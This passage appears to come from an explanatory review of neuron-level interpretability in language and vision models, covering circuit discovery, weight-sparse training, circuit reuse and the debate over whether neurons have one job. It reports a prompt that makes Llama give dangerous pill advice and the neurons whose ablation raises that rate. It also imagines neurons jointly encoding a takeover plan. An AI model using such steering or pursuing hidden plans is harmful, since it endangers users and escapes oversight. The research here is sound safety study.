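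The researchers then ran the whole system on the state capitals, using 64 groups. Before any ablation, Llama answered "Austin" with a probability of 96.5%. Ablating a group labelled "capital city first token" changed the top answer to "Texas", at 93.4%, which agrees with the earlier result for L23/N8079-. Ablating a group labelled "Dallas Texas" lowered "Austin" to 52.7% and raised "Oklahoma" to 22.1%. Ablating a group labelled as opposing southern capitals raised "Austin", which it had been suppressing, to 98.4%.

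This removes the suspicion that the two-step circuit exists only because people looked for it. The division into groups is less convincing. On a standard measure of how well groups separate, which runs from −1 to 1, the 64 groups scored only 0.19. Ablating most of them also had little effect on the answer. The label "Dallas Texas" suggests that the system may have merged the city with the state. These were separate groups in the hand-made circuit, and their separation was the evidence for the first step.

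Arora and colleagues also applied the system to a harder case, a known prompt in which a hurried user complains about earlier advice and asks about some leftover pills. Llama gave dangerous advice in 28% of 50 answers. Ablating a group of 13 neurons that respond to "pills" raised this rate to 88%, and doubling their activations lowered it to 20%. Ablating a group of 23 neurons that respond to the word "ridiculous" in the complaint had the opposite effect, lowering the rate to 12%, and doubling their activations raised it to 90%.

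These small groups have large effects, and nobody had to guess in advance that "ridiculous" would matter. But ablation can confirm that a group matters without confirming its label, and one of the other labels was misleading. Ablating a group labelled "urgent medication reminders" stopped the dangerous answers completely, which the researchers think happened because the group helps the model follow instructions in general.

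### Models built for cleaner neurons

Developers can also try to make neurons easier to read during training. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Softmax Linear Units*, gave transformers a different nonlinearity, called SoLU. *Anthropic's SoLU (Softmax Linear Unit)*, a summary of the work, gives the formula:

SoLU(x) = x × softmax(x)

Here x is the list of inputs to all the neurons in a layer, and softmax turns them into positive shares that add up to 1. A larger input gets a disproportionately larger share. If four neurons have inputs of 4, 1, 1 and 1, the first gets a share of 0.87 and an activation of 3.48, while the others each have an activation of 0.04. If all four have inputs of 4, each gets a share of 0.25 and an activation of only 1. A feature that relies on one neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while a feature spread evenly over several loses much of it.

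In blinded tests, people found that more of the neurons in SoLU models responded to something they could name. *Softmax Linear Units* reports little or no loss in performance. Elhage and colleagues also found some evidence of superposition, so other features may still have been spread over many neurons.

A more recent approach restricts the connections instead. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) trained small models on Python code at OpenAI, setting all but the largest weights to zero after each training step. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 survived, so each neuron could read from and write to only a few places. This makes it harder for the model to spread a concept over many neurons.

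They tested the models on 20 simple tasks, such as choosing between a single and a double quotation mark to end a string. For each task they searched for the smallest circuit that kept the model's error below a fixed level when they ablated everything else. The circuits had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in an ordinary model that predicted code equally well.

The circuit for quotation marks has 12 nodes and 9 edges, few enough to follow completely. One neuron in the first MLP responds to any opening quotation mark, and another is positive for a double mark and negative for a single one. At the end of the string, an attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the value of the second, which determines the closing mark. Unlike Anthropic's graphs, this circuit explains why the head attends where it does.

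In a second case, the researchers used a circuit to predict a mistake. The model has to close a list of numbers with one bracket, or with two if the list is inside another list. It estimates the nesting depth by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the tokens so far. Two open brackets among 40 tokens give an average of 2/40 = 0.05, the same as one open bracket among 20, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a short flat one. It did fail on longer lists, and so did ordinary models of similar ability. Few explanations in this field have led to a new prediction that proved correct.

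Gao and colleagues interpreted only three circuits in this detail, chosen because they looked simple, and each took about a day. Some nodes kept a single meaning on all the training text, but others did not. A follow-up, *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), studies a smaller unit, the single weight. It finds that a substantial share of the surviving weights have their own explanation, which was not true of the weights in Pythia-70m, an ordinary model.

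Weight-sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and Gao and colleagues think they are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. The team has also struggled to keep circuits readable in models with more than tens of millions of nonzero weights. As an alternative, it has begun to train a sparse model alongside an existing ordinary one, with "bridges" that translate activations between the two at every layer. If the sparse model follows the same steps as the ordinary one, researchers could read the sparse model's circuits instead of the ordinary model's, but the results so far are preliminary.

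## Whether circuits recur across examples and differ between tasks

In Arora and colleagues' tests, about 200 neurons were enough for subject-verb agreement, but the sentences in each test followed a single template. On more varied examples, a model might use different neurons each time, and the same neurons might appear in circuits for unrelated tasks. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) checked five models for both problems. They compared circuits of neurons with circuits of components, meaning whole attention heads and MLP blocks.

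### Consistency and specificity

Researchers usually require a circuit to be both sufficient and necessary for a behaviour, and they measure this with the faithfulness and completeness scores. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues, 2024) turned such requirements into statistical tests and applied them to six published circuits. Few circuits fully meet these requirements. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) estimates that a circuit typically explains 60 to 80% of the variation in a behaviour, and names redundant pathways as one obstacle to explaining more.

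Li and Subramani propose two further requirements. A circuit is consistent if most of its units recur across individual examples of the task. It is specific if it differs from the circuits for unrelated tasks.

A circuit can be necessary and sufficient for a task without recurring across the task's examples or being specific to that task. Suppose a model solves half of its addition problems with neuron a and the other half with neuron b, and also needs neuron z for everything it does. The circuit {a, b, z} is necessary and sufficient for addition as a whole, but no single problem uses both a and b, and ablating z would also ruin the model's translations. *Bigram Subnetworks* (2025) sets a stricter standard, calling a circuit complete only if it contains every parameter affecting the behaviour, but this would not help because such a circuit would still have to include z.

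Others had already noticed that circuits can be unstable. *Certified Circuits* (2026) warns that switching to equivalent examples of the same concept can produce a substantially different circuit. *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization* (2025) proposes a measure of how consistent a model's circuit is across parts of a task.

### Measuring reuse

Li and Subramani's six tasks are two-digit addition, Boolean logic ("true and (false or true)"), the "Mary and John" task, multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects in a passage (CopyColors), and the easy and hard sets of ARC, a collection of multiple-choice science questions. The models are Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.2 3B, each in base and instruction-tuned versions, and Qwen3 4B.

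For each task, they took 1,000 examples and paired each one with a version that had a different correct answer. They scored every unit by attribution and kept the top-scoring 10%, which gave each example its own circuit. The task circuit then consists of the units that appear in at least half of the example circuits. Reuse is the average, over all the examples, of

units in both the example's circuit and the task circuit / units in the example's circuit

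Suppose three examples have the circuits {a, b, c}, {a, b, d} and {a, e, f}. Unit a appears in all three and b in two, so the task circuit is {a, b}.

| Example's circuit | Units also in the task circuit | Share |
|---|---|---|
| {a, b, c} | a, b | 2/3 |
| {a, b, d} | a, b | 2/3 |
| {a, e, f} | a | 1/3 |

The mean is 5/9, or about 0.56. If a unit had to appear in every example, the task circuit would be {a} and reuse would fall to 0.33.

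Li and Subramani scored the units with two attribution methods: RelP, which Arora and colleagues had used, and EAP-IG, which uses integrated gradients with five steps.

| Result with 10% circuits | EAP-IG | RelP |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, components | 88.6% | 78.4% |
| Median reuse, neurons | 3.9% | 4.5% |
| Average specificity gap, components | 0.7 points | 5.4 points |
| Average specificity gap, neurons | 29.4 points | 26.8 points |

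Most of a component circuit therefore recurs from one example to the next, unlike most of a neuron circuit. Neuron reuse is still far above chance. If every example's circuit were a random 10% of the neurons, each neuron would appear in about 100 of the 1,000 circuits. None would come near the 500 needed to count as reused, so reuse would be zero.

The published percentages may not follow the formula exactly. Li and Subramani also list how many neurons each task circuit contains, and the medians of 3.9% and 4.5% match a simpler ratio, the size of the task circuit divided by the size of an example's circuit. For the three toy circuits this ratio is 0.67 instead of 0.56, and with a 50% threshold it can be up to twice the true reuse. That difference is too small to explain the contrast between components and neurons. When a unit has to appear in every example, the two calculations agree, and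 under EAP-IG they give an average of 38.5% for components and almost zero for neurons.

### Damage to other tasks

To measure specificity, Li and Subramani ablated task circuits and tested the model on 200 new examples of each task. The specificity gap is

gap = accuracy lost on a task when its own circuit is ablated − average accuracy lost when another task's circuit is ablated

If ablating the addition circuit lowers performance on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating each of the other five circuits lowers it by 20 points on average, the gap is 40 points. A gap near zero means that ablating a task's own circuit hurts performance on that task about as much as ablating another task's circuit does.

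Component circuits had almost no gap under EAP-IG. In Gemma 2 2B, this is largely because of their size. The model has 234 components, so a 10% circuit contains about 24, of which between 20 and 24 are MLP blocks. The model has only 26 MLP blocks, so the circuits for any two tasks must share most of them, and ablating that many will damage almost any task. The circuits for Boolean logic and "Mary and John" were identical.

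The circuits in Llama and Qwen are more varied, with attention heads making up between half and three quarters of most of them, but hardly more specific. Their average gaps under EAP-IG ranged from −0.6 to 2.7 points. The components that all six tasks share in the base Llama model are mostly MLP blocks, along with three attention heads. One head sends most of its attention to the marker at the start of the text. Another attends mainly to the prompt itself, including the digits in addition problems and the names in "Mary and John" sentences. It may find the important words whatever the task.

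Li and Subramani suggest that such sharing may be a real property of the model rather than a failure of the method. They cite Merullo and colleagues, who found a 78% overlap between the attention heads used for "Mary and John" and those used for a task about coloured objects. Merullo and colleagues attributed the overlap to both tasks requiring the model to copy a word from the prompt. But Li and Subramani found about as much overlap between tasks with no obvious step in common, such as addition and science questions.

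A further experiment, on training checkpoints of the open model OLMo-2-1B, suggests that consistency can be high before a model has learned a task. Component reuse was highest within the first 32 billion tokens of training and then declined. Accuracy on addition, CopyColors and the science questions was close to chance during that early period, so the components that recurred then can't have been a mechanism for solving those tasks.

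Neuron circuits were much more specific, and the gap grew slightly when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros. Only the two sets of science questions had circuits that overlapped substantially. Even so, ablating another task's neurons in Gemma 2 2B reduced accuracy on CopyColors, addition and the science questions by 26 to 31% of its normal level.

The neuron gaps also depend on circuit size as well as specificity, because some task circuits are much larger than others. In the base Llama model, the CopyColors circuit has about 6,800 neurons and the one for hard science questions has 200. Some of the gap for CopyColors may come from ablating more neurons, while the gap for the science questions may be an underestimate. Ablating equal numbers of the highest-scoring neurons from each task would be a fairer comparison.

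### Two attribution methods, two circuits

EAP-IG and RelP agreed on the general contrast between components and neurons, but often disagreed about which units belong in a circuit. Their component scores for the same example had an average rank correlation of only 0.36. To compare whole circuits, Li and Subramani used the Jaccard index:

overlap = units in both circuits / units in either circuit

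The circuits {a, b} and {a, g} have an overlap of 1/3 because they share one of their three distinct members. For the same task, the circuits from the two methods had an average overlap of 0.23 for components and 0.16 for neurons. Under EAP-IG, the component circuits of two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56. Component circuits therefore differed more, on average, between methods than between tasks under EAP-IG.

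The methods treat signs differently when they score components, which may explain part of the disagreement. EAP-IG adds up the absolute scores of a component's outgoing connections, so a component with connections scoring +3 and −3 gets 6. RelP lets positive and negative effects cancel, so it could give the same component 0. But both methods keep the sign when they score neurons, and their neuron circuits overlapped even less.

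Ablation is one way to compare EAP-IG and RelP, two methods for finding circuits. Li and Subramani measured how much more accuracy fell when they ablated a task's circuit than when they ablated a random set of units of the same size and type, then divided the difference by the model's normal accuracy. For example, if accuracy is normally 80%, and falls to 70% with random units ablated and to 30% with the circuit ablated, the result is 40/80, or 0.5. Component circuits averaged 0.56 under EAP-IG and 0.11 under RelP, so EAP-IG seems to select components that matter more.

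That comparison may favor EAP-IG in the Gemma models, because its circuits leave too few MLP blocks to draw a random set of the same type. Neuron circuits averaged 0.49 under EAP-IG and 0.50 under RelP. Ablating two rather different lists of neurons did about equal damage, so harm to a task from ablating a list is weak evidence that the list is the task's only circuit, or even its best one.

### Is 10% too large?

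Li and Subramani conclude that components are too coarse to isolate what is particular to a task, while neurons are too fine to describe the task as a whole. Their conclusion about neurons depends on circuits containing the top 10% of a model's neurons. In these models that is between about 22,900 and 35,000 neurons, over a hundred times the 200 that sufficed for subject-verb agreement in earlier work. The lowest-ranked neurons in these circuits probably have little effect, and small differences between examples could decide which of them make the top 10%.

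Weak neurons seem to explain only part of the inconsistency. Li and Subramani also tested circuits of 1%. The median ratio of task circuit size to example circuit size, calculated as before, is about 9% under EAP-IG and 7% under RelP. Under EAP-IG, the ratio ranges from about 1% for hard science questions to 32% for CopyColors, depending on the model. Smaller circuits are more consistent, but most of their neurons still change from one example to the next. Even these circuits have between 2,300 and 3,500 neurons, so the results don't show how often neurons in a 200-neuron circuit would recur.

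Examples can still have something important in common when reuse is low. With 10% circuits and EAP-IG, a typical task circuit has about 1,100 neurons, less than 0.5% of the model's total. Ablating task circuits removed about half of the models' accuracy, beyond the loss from ablating random neurons. Reuse is low because the size of each small shared set is divided by the length of a list of at least 22,900 neurons.

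A random set of neurons is a weak comparison because many neurons contribute little to any given task. A stricter one would use neurons that score highly on some examples but don't recur. Researchers would also need to test whether the shared neurons are enough for the task when the rest are ablated, as Arora and colleagues did for agreement. Arora and colleagues ranked neurons using all of a task's sentences together, whereas Li and Subramani count how many examples each neuron appears in. A neuron with a huge effect on only a third of the examples might rank highly by its average score but would miss the 50% threshold.

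### Interchangeable neurons

A model could also use different neurons to carry out the same mechanism on different examples. Suppose five neurons all detect plural nouns, and each sentence strongly activates two of them, depending on the noun. If all five are activated equally often, each appears in 40% of the example circuits. None reaches the 50% threshold, so the task circuit is empty and reuse is zero. If a researcher treated the five neurons as one unit, that unit would appear in every circuit and reuse would be 100%.

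Neurons that do the same job lower reuse only if different examples activate different members of the group, or if the members score so close to the cut-off that small differences decide which ones the circuit includes. If all five activated equally on every sentence, they would have similar scores and could all recur together.

Experiments with a riddle about *The Lion King* suggest that different subsets of one neuron group may be able to do the same job, but Li and Subramani did not test for this. A researcher could first group neurons by their inputs and outputs, as Arora and colleagues' automatic system does, and then measure reuse for the groups. A researcher could also ablate every neuron outside one example's circuit and run the model on a different example. If the neurons are interchangeable, the model should often still get the answer right.

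Features provide an indirect test, because one feature can combine several neurons that tend to be active together. Li and Subramani repeated their experiments in Gemma 2 2B using published SAEs with 16,384 features per layer. On addition, reuse rose from 4% for neurons to 41% for features, as we would expect if different problems use different members of the same neuron groups. But on Boolean logic and the science questions, feature reuse was still only 2 to 5%. Across all six tasks, reuse averaged 17.3% for features and 9.4% for neurons, and addition accounted for most of the difference.

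Feature circuits were about as specific as neuron circuits and had roughly a tenth as many units, but they were less consistent than component circuits. SAEs with four times as many features didn't raise reuse on the three tasks that Li and Subramani retested. These results are preliminary because they come from a single model and the SAEs failed to reconstruct up to 53% of the variation in a layer's activations. Li and Subramani kept this missing part fixed while they ablated features, so any role it played in a task stayed intact.

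### Explaining a task or a single answer

Some tasks should have low reuse even if every circuit is correct. Two science questions may need different facts, so the neurons that supply those facts need not recur. Similarly, if the question about Dallas were part of a set about cities all over the United States, the features for Texas would appear in only a few of the circuits and fall below the 50% threshold, while "say a capital" would probably reach it. The task circuit would then show that the model answers with a capital, but not that it first identifies the state.

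In "Mary and John", Li and Subramani ablated the 256 features shared by at least half of the examples, and the model still answered every question correctly. When they instead ablated the top 10% of features for each example, the log-probability of the correct name fell by 12 to 20 nats, making it at least 160,000 times less likely. They conclude that the shared features represent the sentence template, while the features that select the name differ from one sentence to the next.

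A researcher who wants to explain one answer can use all of that example's units, whether or not they recur in other examples. The researcher still needs to check the explanation by intervention. Low reuse isn't evidence against the explanation, but it does mean the researcher can't assume the same units will produce the next answer.

Explaining a task requires saying what its examples have in common, and a list of units chosen by majority vote may not show this. The post *transformer circuit faithfulness metrics are not robust* goes further and argues that the "correct circuit for a set of prompts is undefined". It also reports that, when tested with a more precise method, the original circuit for "Mary and John" was much less faithful than claimed.

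An explanation in terms of roles could apply even when the units change from one question to the next. In the questions about capitals, one role would be identifying the state. The Texas units would fill it for Dallas and the California units for Oakland. Lindsey and colleagues' swaps between states support this kind of explanation in Haiku. To test it in neurons, researchers would need to identify the units that fill each role on some questions, predict which units fill the same role on new questions, and check the predictions by swapping those units.

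## The cat-and-car neuron and the claim that most neurons have one job

Li and Subramani's circuits show which neurons matter for an answer, but a list of neurons explains little if most of them respond to several unrelated things. The best-known example of such a neuron is in InceptionV1, an image-recognition model from 2014. *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper by Olah, Cammarata and colleagues, originally described it as responding to "cat faces, fronts of cars, and cat legs". *God Help Us, Let's Try To Understand AI Monosemanticity*, a popular introduction to the subject, quotes that description.

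Cammarata, who co-wrote the paper, has since rejected its interpretation. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, he argues that the neuron has one job, as do most neurons in modern language models. He describes this view as a working hypothesis. Goodfire, where he works, published the essay on 15 October 2026.

### A car among the dog neurons

*Zoom In* also described a circuit that seemed to show how the mixing happens. InceptionV1 has a clean car detector, but in the next layer the car feature seemed to be spread over several neurons that mainly respond to dogs. Olah and Cammarata thought the network was storing the car feature as a combination of dog neurons, from which later neurons recovered it, and they called this superposition.

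Storing a car feature across several dog neurons only works if a later neuron reads their combined activity. Suppose a car activates three dog neurons equally, while a dog usually activates just one of them. A later neuron with equal weights on all three and a strongly negative bias would then respond to cars and ignore most dogs. Cammarata now says that no later neuron reads the combination, and that he knows of no other published circuit with this structure. If he is right, the circuit is not evidence for superposition. But one failed example from an image model doesn't show that superposition is absent elsewhere.

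It also doesn't show that neurons have one job each, because a neuron can be polysemantic without superposition. *Superposition is not “just” neuron polysemanticity* gives the example of features that lie at right angles to one another, and so aren't in superposition, but don't line up with the network's neurons. Cammarata therefore needs separate evidence that the things in each apparent mixture have something in common.

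### A detector for V shapes

His first piece of evidence is the cat-and-car neuron. Cammarata had seen the images that activate it most strongly hundreds of times before he spent a few seconds asking what one thing they might share, and decided it was a V shape. IBTimes UK's *Neural Networks Are 'Already Clean'* reports that the neuron also responds to fox faces and V-shaped flames, while rounded shapes have the opposite effect. Hindustan Times' *AI models may not be so opaque after all* adds that it responds to pool tables, but not to a dobermann's face or a snail's shell.

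These images differ in how much they help to choose between the old label and the new one:

| Image | Prediction from "cat faces and car fronts" | Prediction from "V shapes" | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cat face | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| V-shaped flame | No | Yes | Yes |
| Pool table | No | Yes, if its corners count | Yes |
| Snail's shell | No | No | No |
| Dobermann's face | No | Depends on the ears | No |

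The flame is the best evidence, because only the new label predicts it. The snail's shell fits both labels. The dobermann is harder to interpret, because some owners have their dogs' ears cropped to stand up in points. Hindustan Times describes the neuron as identifying pointy objects, so it should have responded if the dog in the picture had cropped ears. The neuron might need a particular kind of V, but that narrower label would need its own test on new pictures. The new label also doesn't explain the cat legs in the original description, unless their outlines happen to meet at an angle.

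A researcher could test the label with plain drawings of Vs at different angles and photographs of Scottish Folds, a breed of cat whose ears lie flat. If the drawings barely activated the neuron and the cats activated it strongly, the V could be only part of what it detects.

Neuroscientists have the same problem with real brains, because for decades they chose the pictures themselves, mostly of faces, houses and animals. Harvard's *Kempner researchers harness generative AI to reveal what neurons ‘want’* describes how Binxu Wang and Carlos Ponce instead use generative AI to produce test images based on the neurons' responses, which has revealed unexpected preferences. A similar search might settle whether the cat-and-car neuron responds most strongly to a bare V.

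Cammarata says InceptionV1 has more than a hundred neurons of this kind, each detecting a pose that cars, dogs and other objects can share. But some of the model's neurons may still have more than one job. In *The Missing Curve Detectors of InceptionV1*, Gorton (2024) trained SAEs on the model's early layers and found that they could split some polysemantic neurons into cleaner features. Gorton also used them to find curve detectors that were not apparent from individual neurons. So reading neurons one at a time can miss features, even if every neuron in those layers has a describable job.

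### From "iy" to "do it yourself"

A shared shape can't explain every mixture, so Cammarata also proposes a process he calls recursive generalization. During training, a neuron starts responding to things related to what it already detects, and it can then start responding to things related to those. His example is a language-model neuron that first detected "iy", then came to detect "diy", and then "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy". The idea comes from *Multimodal Neurons in Artificial Neural Networks*, a 2021 paper he co-wrote, but at that time he had not watched neurons change during training.

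Each link in the chain makes sense, since "diy" contains "iy" and means "do it yourself". But "iy" and "do it yourself" are related only through "diy". This makes "one job" hard to define, because a chain with enough links can connect almost anything. "Do it yourself" could lead to hammers, and hammers to hammerhead sharks. Whether someone counted a neuron's responses to "iy" and sharks as one job might then depend on whether they knew the chain.

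Recursive generalization and superposition do make different predictions, though. Under superposition, meanings that share a neuron should rarely occur together. If a neuron instead grows into neighbouring territory, its meanings should occur together more often than chance. For two meanings A and B, a researcher could calculate

ratio = share of passages with both / (share with A × share with B)

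Suppose "diy" appears in one passage in 1,000 and "do it yourself" in one in 2,000. If they were independent, both would appear in one passage in two million. If they actually appear together in one in 20,000, the ratio of actual to expected frequency is 100, which suggests that they are related. For an arbitrary pair grouped by superposition, the ratio should be about 1 or lower. The test would miss some real links, such as the one between a word and its translation, because the two may seldom share a passage.

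Researchers could also test recursive generalization by looking at copies of the model saved during training. If it is right, the neuron should respond to "diy" before "do it yourself". A neuron that acquired both "iy" and sharks early, with no intermediate meaning, would be evidence against it. Cammarata says the pattern holds everywhere he has looked, but a fair test would choose neurons at random before anyone had seen how they developed.

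The link between the texts a neuron responds to can be easy to miss when some of them are encoded. One neuron in a large language model responded mostly to "pr" but also to many web addresses containing base64, which turned out to encode words with "pr". This explanation is good because a test could prove it wrong. Words such as "program" can begin with "cHJ" in base64, so the neuron should respond to strings containing "cHJ" but not to similar strings that encode other letters.

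### Retraining InceptionV1

InceptionV1 had problems beyond the cat-and-car neuron, since almost none of the neurons in its last layer were easy to interpret. Cammarata attributes this to the architecture, which made the later layers learn badly, and to weak interpretability tools, which made those layers look worse than they were. He retrained the model with ordinary improvements that other researchers had since developed to help deep layers learn, keeping the size of the model and the training data the same. He reports that 99 to 100% of the neurons in the last layer are now easy to interpret.

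He also trained versions of the improved model across a 300-fold range of sizes. If a shortage of neurons causes polysemanticity, the smaller models should have more neurons that mix unrelated concepts. Instead, their neurons had broader meanings. A small model might have one neuron for cars in general, while a larger one might have separate neurons for different kinds of car.

This is the strongest evidence in the essay against superposition as the cause of InceptionV1's messy layers, because the model became readable without gaining any neurons. But it depends on Cammarata's judgement of what is readable. "Cars" is also an easy case, because English has a word for the broader category. If a small model had one neuron for cars and boats, we might call it a vehicle neuron, but a neuron for cars and cats would have looked like a random mixture until someone thought of the V.

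### Three percentages that do not form a series

For language models, the essay relies on preliminary audits. In Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, Cammarata and his colleagues estimate that about 90% of neuron poles have one main job, often with small related offshoots. About 7% have two related jobs, and 2 to 4% are not yet understood. Cammarata says the results are similar in mixture-of-experts models (which use only some of their MLPs on each token) and in models with trillions of parameters, such as Kimi K3.

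Hindustan Times also covers GPT-2 XL, where Cammarata used modern AI tools to examine 500 randomly chosen neurons and judged that about 70% have just one main meaning. The 2023 labelling project he had started at OpenAI found only 1.7% of the same model's neurons interpretable by what he calls the project's most generous measure.

It is tempting to read these figures as progress from 1.7% to 70% to 90%, but they answer different questions:

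| Figure | Model | Unit | What it measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.7% | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Whether an automatic explanation passed a threshold |
| About 70% | GPT-2 XL | Neuron | Whether the neuron has just one main meaning |
| About 90% | Qwen3-32B | Neuron pole | Whether the pole has one main job, allowing for offshoots |

The neurons in GPT-2 XL did not change between 2023 and 2026, so the rise from 1.7% to 70% must come from better tools, a different standard, or both. A neuron could fail in 2023 because GPT-4 wrote a bad label for it. A neuron with one clear meaning could also fail because no short label predicted how strongly it would respond to each token. To separate these causes, one could write new labels for the 500 neurons and score the labels by the old method. If they also scored badly, most of the rise would come from the change of standard.

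With 500 neurons, the margin of error on 70% is about 4 percentage points in either direction, so chance is not a serious problem. That margin doesn't include disagreement over what counts as a single meaning.

The figure for Qwen3-32B counts poles instead of neurons, which can make a large difference. Suppose a neuron's positive pole responds to Arabic and its negative pole to recipes. Counting poles turns this neuron with two jobs into two units with one job each. If 90% of poles had one job and the two poles of a neuron were independent, both poles would have one job each in only 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of neurons, and some of those neurons would still have two jobs because their poles do different things. Counting poles is reasonable for Qwen, because each sign can have its own effect. The choice hardly matters for GPT-2 XL, because its nonlinearity keeps activations from falling much below zero.

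### How loose is "one job"?

The essay was received enthusiastically. IBTimes UK reports that an OpenAI employee who posts as Roon called the moment historic. Dean Ball was more careful in *The Beauty of Something Grown*, acknowledging that Cammarata might be wrong, or might be right about his breakthrough but wrong about what it means. The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work while the company discussed acquiring or partnering with Goodfire.

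Interpretability researchers were less enthusiastic. Neel Nanda, who leads interpretability at Google DeepMind, called the work interesting but "not a significant update to the big picture of interpretability". He thinks the essay uses too loose a definition of a neuron with a single meaning, and that several of its examples still look polysemantic. *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarises a report in MIT Technology Review, adds that Chris Potts of Stanford University considers the essay little more than a hunch.

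Cammarata largely concedes that the definition is loose. In a note on the 90% figure, he says it depends on how weak an activation one counts, how deep the layer is and what one views as "one thing". For example, one neuron responds strongly to the Titanic and more weakly to other voyages, steam engines and other technology of the period. He included a figure only because early readers felt lost without one. When he looked more closely at some small samples and considered only strong activations, about 97% of neurons were not arbitrary mixtures.

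That last phrase is a weaker claim than "one job". A neuron for steam engines and ocean voyages isn't an arbitrary mixture, but it may well have two jobs. Cammarata thinks the exact count matters less than why two things share a neuron, and would treat two or three meanings in one neuron as a group. This is a sensible way to study neurons, but it means we can't use the 90% figure to settle the dispute with Nanda, who could look at the same neurons and reach a much lower number.

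He also warns that tools can find too many jobs for a neuron. His audit tool judged context only from the words before a token, so it listed some unrelated jobs for the Titanic neuron. On closer inspection, the neuron was often detecting that the word "boat" was about to come next. Such corrections are legitimate, but an auditor who rechecks only the neurons that seem to have several jobs will push up the share counted as having one. A fair auditor would spend as long looking for a second job in the neurons that seem to have only one.

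A commenter on *superposition is not just neuron polysemanticity*, the Alignment Forum copy of the earlier post, had already suggested that a model's concepts might be simple but unfamiliar to the person looking. For example, someone who knew little thermodynamics might not recognise a direction that tracked entropy. Pichat and colleagues say much the same about their neuron for tobacco and Croatia. Cammarata goes further by naming the missing concepts, so other people can check them.

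Leo Gao, first author of the OpenAI study of weight-sparse models, proposed a stricter standard for SAE features before the essay appeared. In a reply to Bushnaq (2024), in *Lucius Bushnaq's Shortform*, he suggested judging features partly by whether researchers can give necessary and sufficient explanations of when they activate. For the Titanic neuron, "the Titanic" would be necessary if the neuron never activated without it, and sufficient if the neuron always activated with it. The neuron's responses to other voyages show that the Titanic isn't necessary, at least if weak activations count. A longer explanation could include those voyages, but it might then no longer describe one job.

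### The technical companion

On 10 November, Goodfire released the companion paper promised in the essay. In *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) studied the mixture-of-experts model Qwen3.6-35B-A3B. Each of its layers has many small MLPs, called experts, and a router chooses a few of them for each token.

In the companion paper, Tigges and colleagues trace which earlier neurons activate each neuron and which later neurons use its output, then group these small circuits into "modes". Two texts belong to the same mode if the neuron does the same thing in both, even if the texts have different subjects and don't look alike. They find that most neurons have a single mode or one that matters overwhelmingly more than the rest, but say that some neurons are genuinely polysemantic.

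This is a better definition of a job than the essay's, although it still depends on how similar two circuits must be to share a mode. The companion counts two modes for one neuron, a main one for Colorado and a rare one for tornadoes. A reader could still describe that neuron as having one job, because the two words share most of their letters or because Colorado has many tornadoes.

In the companion, Tigges and colleagues also try to justify concentrating on strong activations. In the experts the router had chosen, they kept the strongest 7.8% of activations on each token and set the others to zero, which raised the model's loss by 2.9%. If the loss began at 2 nats, that increase would cut the typical probability of the correct token by about 6%. So a label that covers only strong activations misses less than the tests on GPT-2 XL might suggest.

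It is debatable how much less. Bushnaq points out that the same rise in loss is much worse for a good model than for a bad one, and prefers to measure the damage by how much less computing power it would take to train a model that bad. The test's main outside check, *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), covers 23 open models and allows each the same 2.9% rise in loss. In the Gemma 3 family, the share of neurons that a model had to keep fell from 37.9% in the smallest model to 21.5% in the largest. But the largest has 36 times as many neurons, so the number kept on each token rose from about 14,000 to 286,000.

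Goodfire's 7.8% figure also leaves out an expert that is active on every token. When inneratom-ai included it, the model kept about 18% of its active neurons under Goodfire's rule. It could stay within the same loss with 12% if the neurons to keep were chosen from all of them together. Even a neuron that is strongly active on only one token in 10,000 could still respond to two unrelated things, such as Arabic and recipes.

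In two other mixture-of-experts models, inneratom-ai found that the router makes neurons look more selective than they are. The router sends each expert only certain tokens, so the expert's neurons have fewer chances to respond to something unrelated. When a simple clustering algorithm sorted the tokens instead of the router, the neurons looked almost as selective. This may not apply to Goodfire's model, where the choice of expert depends much less on which token it is.

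### Pointed objects and socks

Nanda doubts that a model would be safe to rely on even if every neuron had one job and a correct label, because it would be hard to guarantee that the labels gave a complete picture. In an example from Hindustan Times, the labels don't reveal that a neuron for pointed objects, which is harmless alone, takes part in a plan to take over the world when it is active together with a neuron for socks.

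A researcher can measure whether two neurons have such a joint effect by ablating them separately and together:

interaction = effect of ablating both − effect of ablating A − effect of ablating B

If ablating either neuron lowers a harmful answer's logit by 0.1, and ablating both lowers it by 2.0, the interaction is 1.8, so nearly all of the effect comes from ablating them together. But a layer with 10,000 neurons contains about 50 million pairs, and a plan could depend on 20 neurons at once. Testing every combination is impossible, so researchers need a way to choose which ones to test.

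*Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models* searches directly for groups of neurons, without specifying beforehand what they should do. One group has six neurons, spread over six layers. The researchers kept these and four neurons that are always active, and removed everything else that the MLPs in those layers compute. The predictions changed very little, with a median KL divergence of 0.053 (a measure of the difference between two sets of probabilities, where 0 means they are identical). For many prompts, however, the search found no such group. It may have missed some, or those answers may depend on many neurons.

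*Media Monitor* also reports a far lower figure from Jacob Hilton of the Alignment Research Center, who estimates that the field can explain less than 0.01% of what happens inside the best models. He thinks the essay gives the public an unrealistic picture. His figure and Cammarata's 90% can both be roughly right, because someone can know what each neuron responds to without knowing how the neurons together produce the model's behavior.

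Cammarata expects neurons to get easier to understand as researchers understand more of them, because each neuron has to make sense alongside all the neurons connected to it, as in a crossword. *Media Monitor* reports that he also thinks some people have taken his claims too far, and that he accepts that researchers don't yet know how much combinations of neurons matter. The crossword argument seems reasonable for common behaviour, where every neuron appears in many examples. It is less reassuring about a dangerous combination that has never occurred in the text researchers study.

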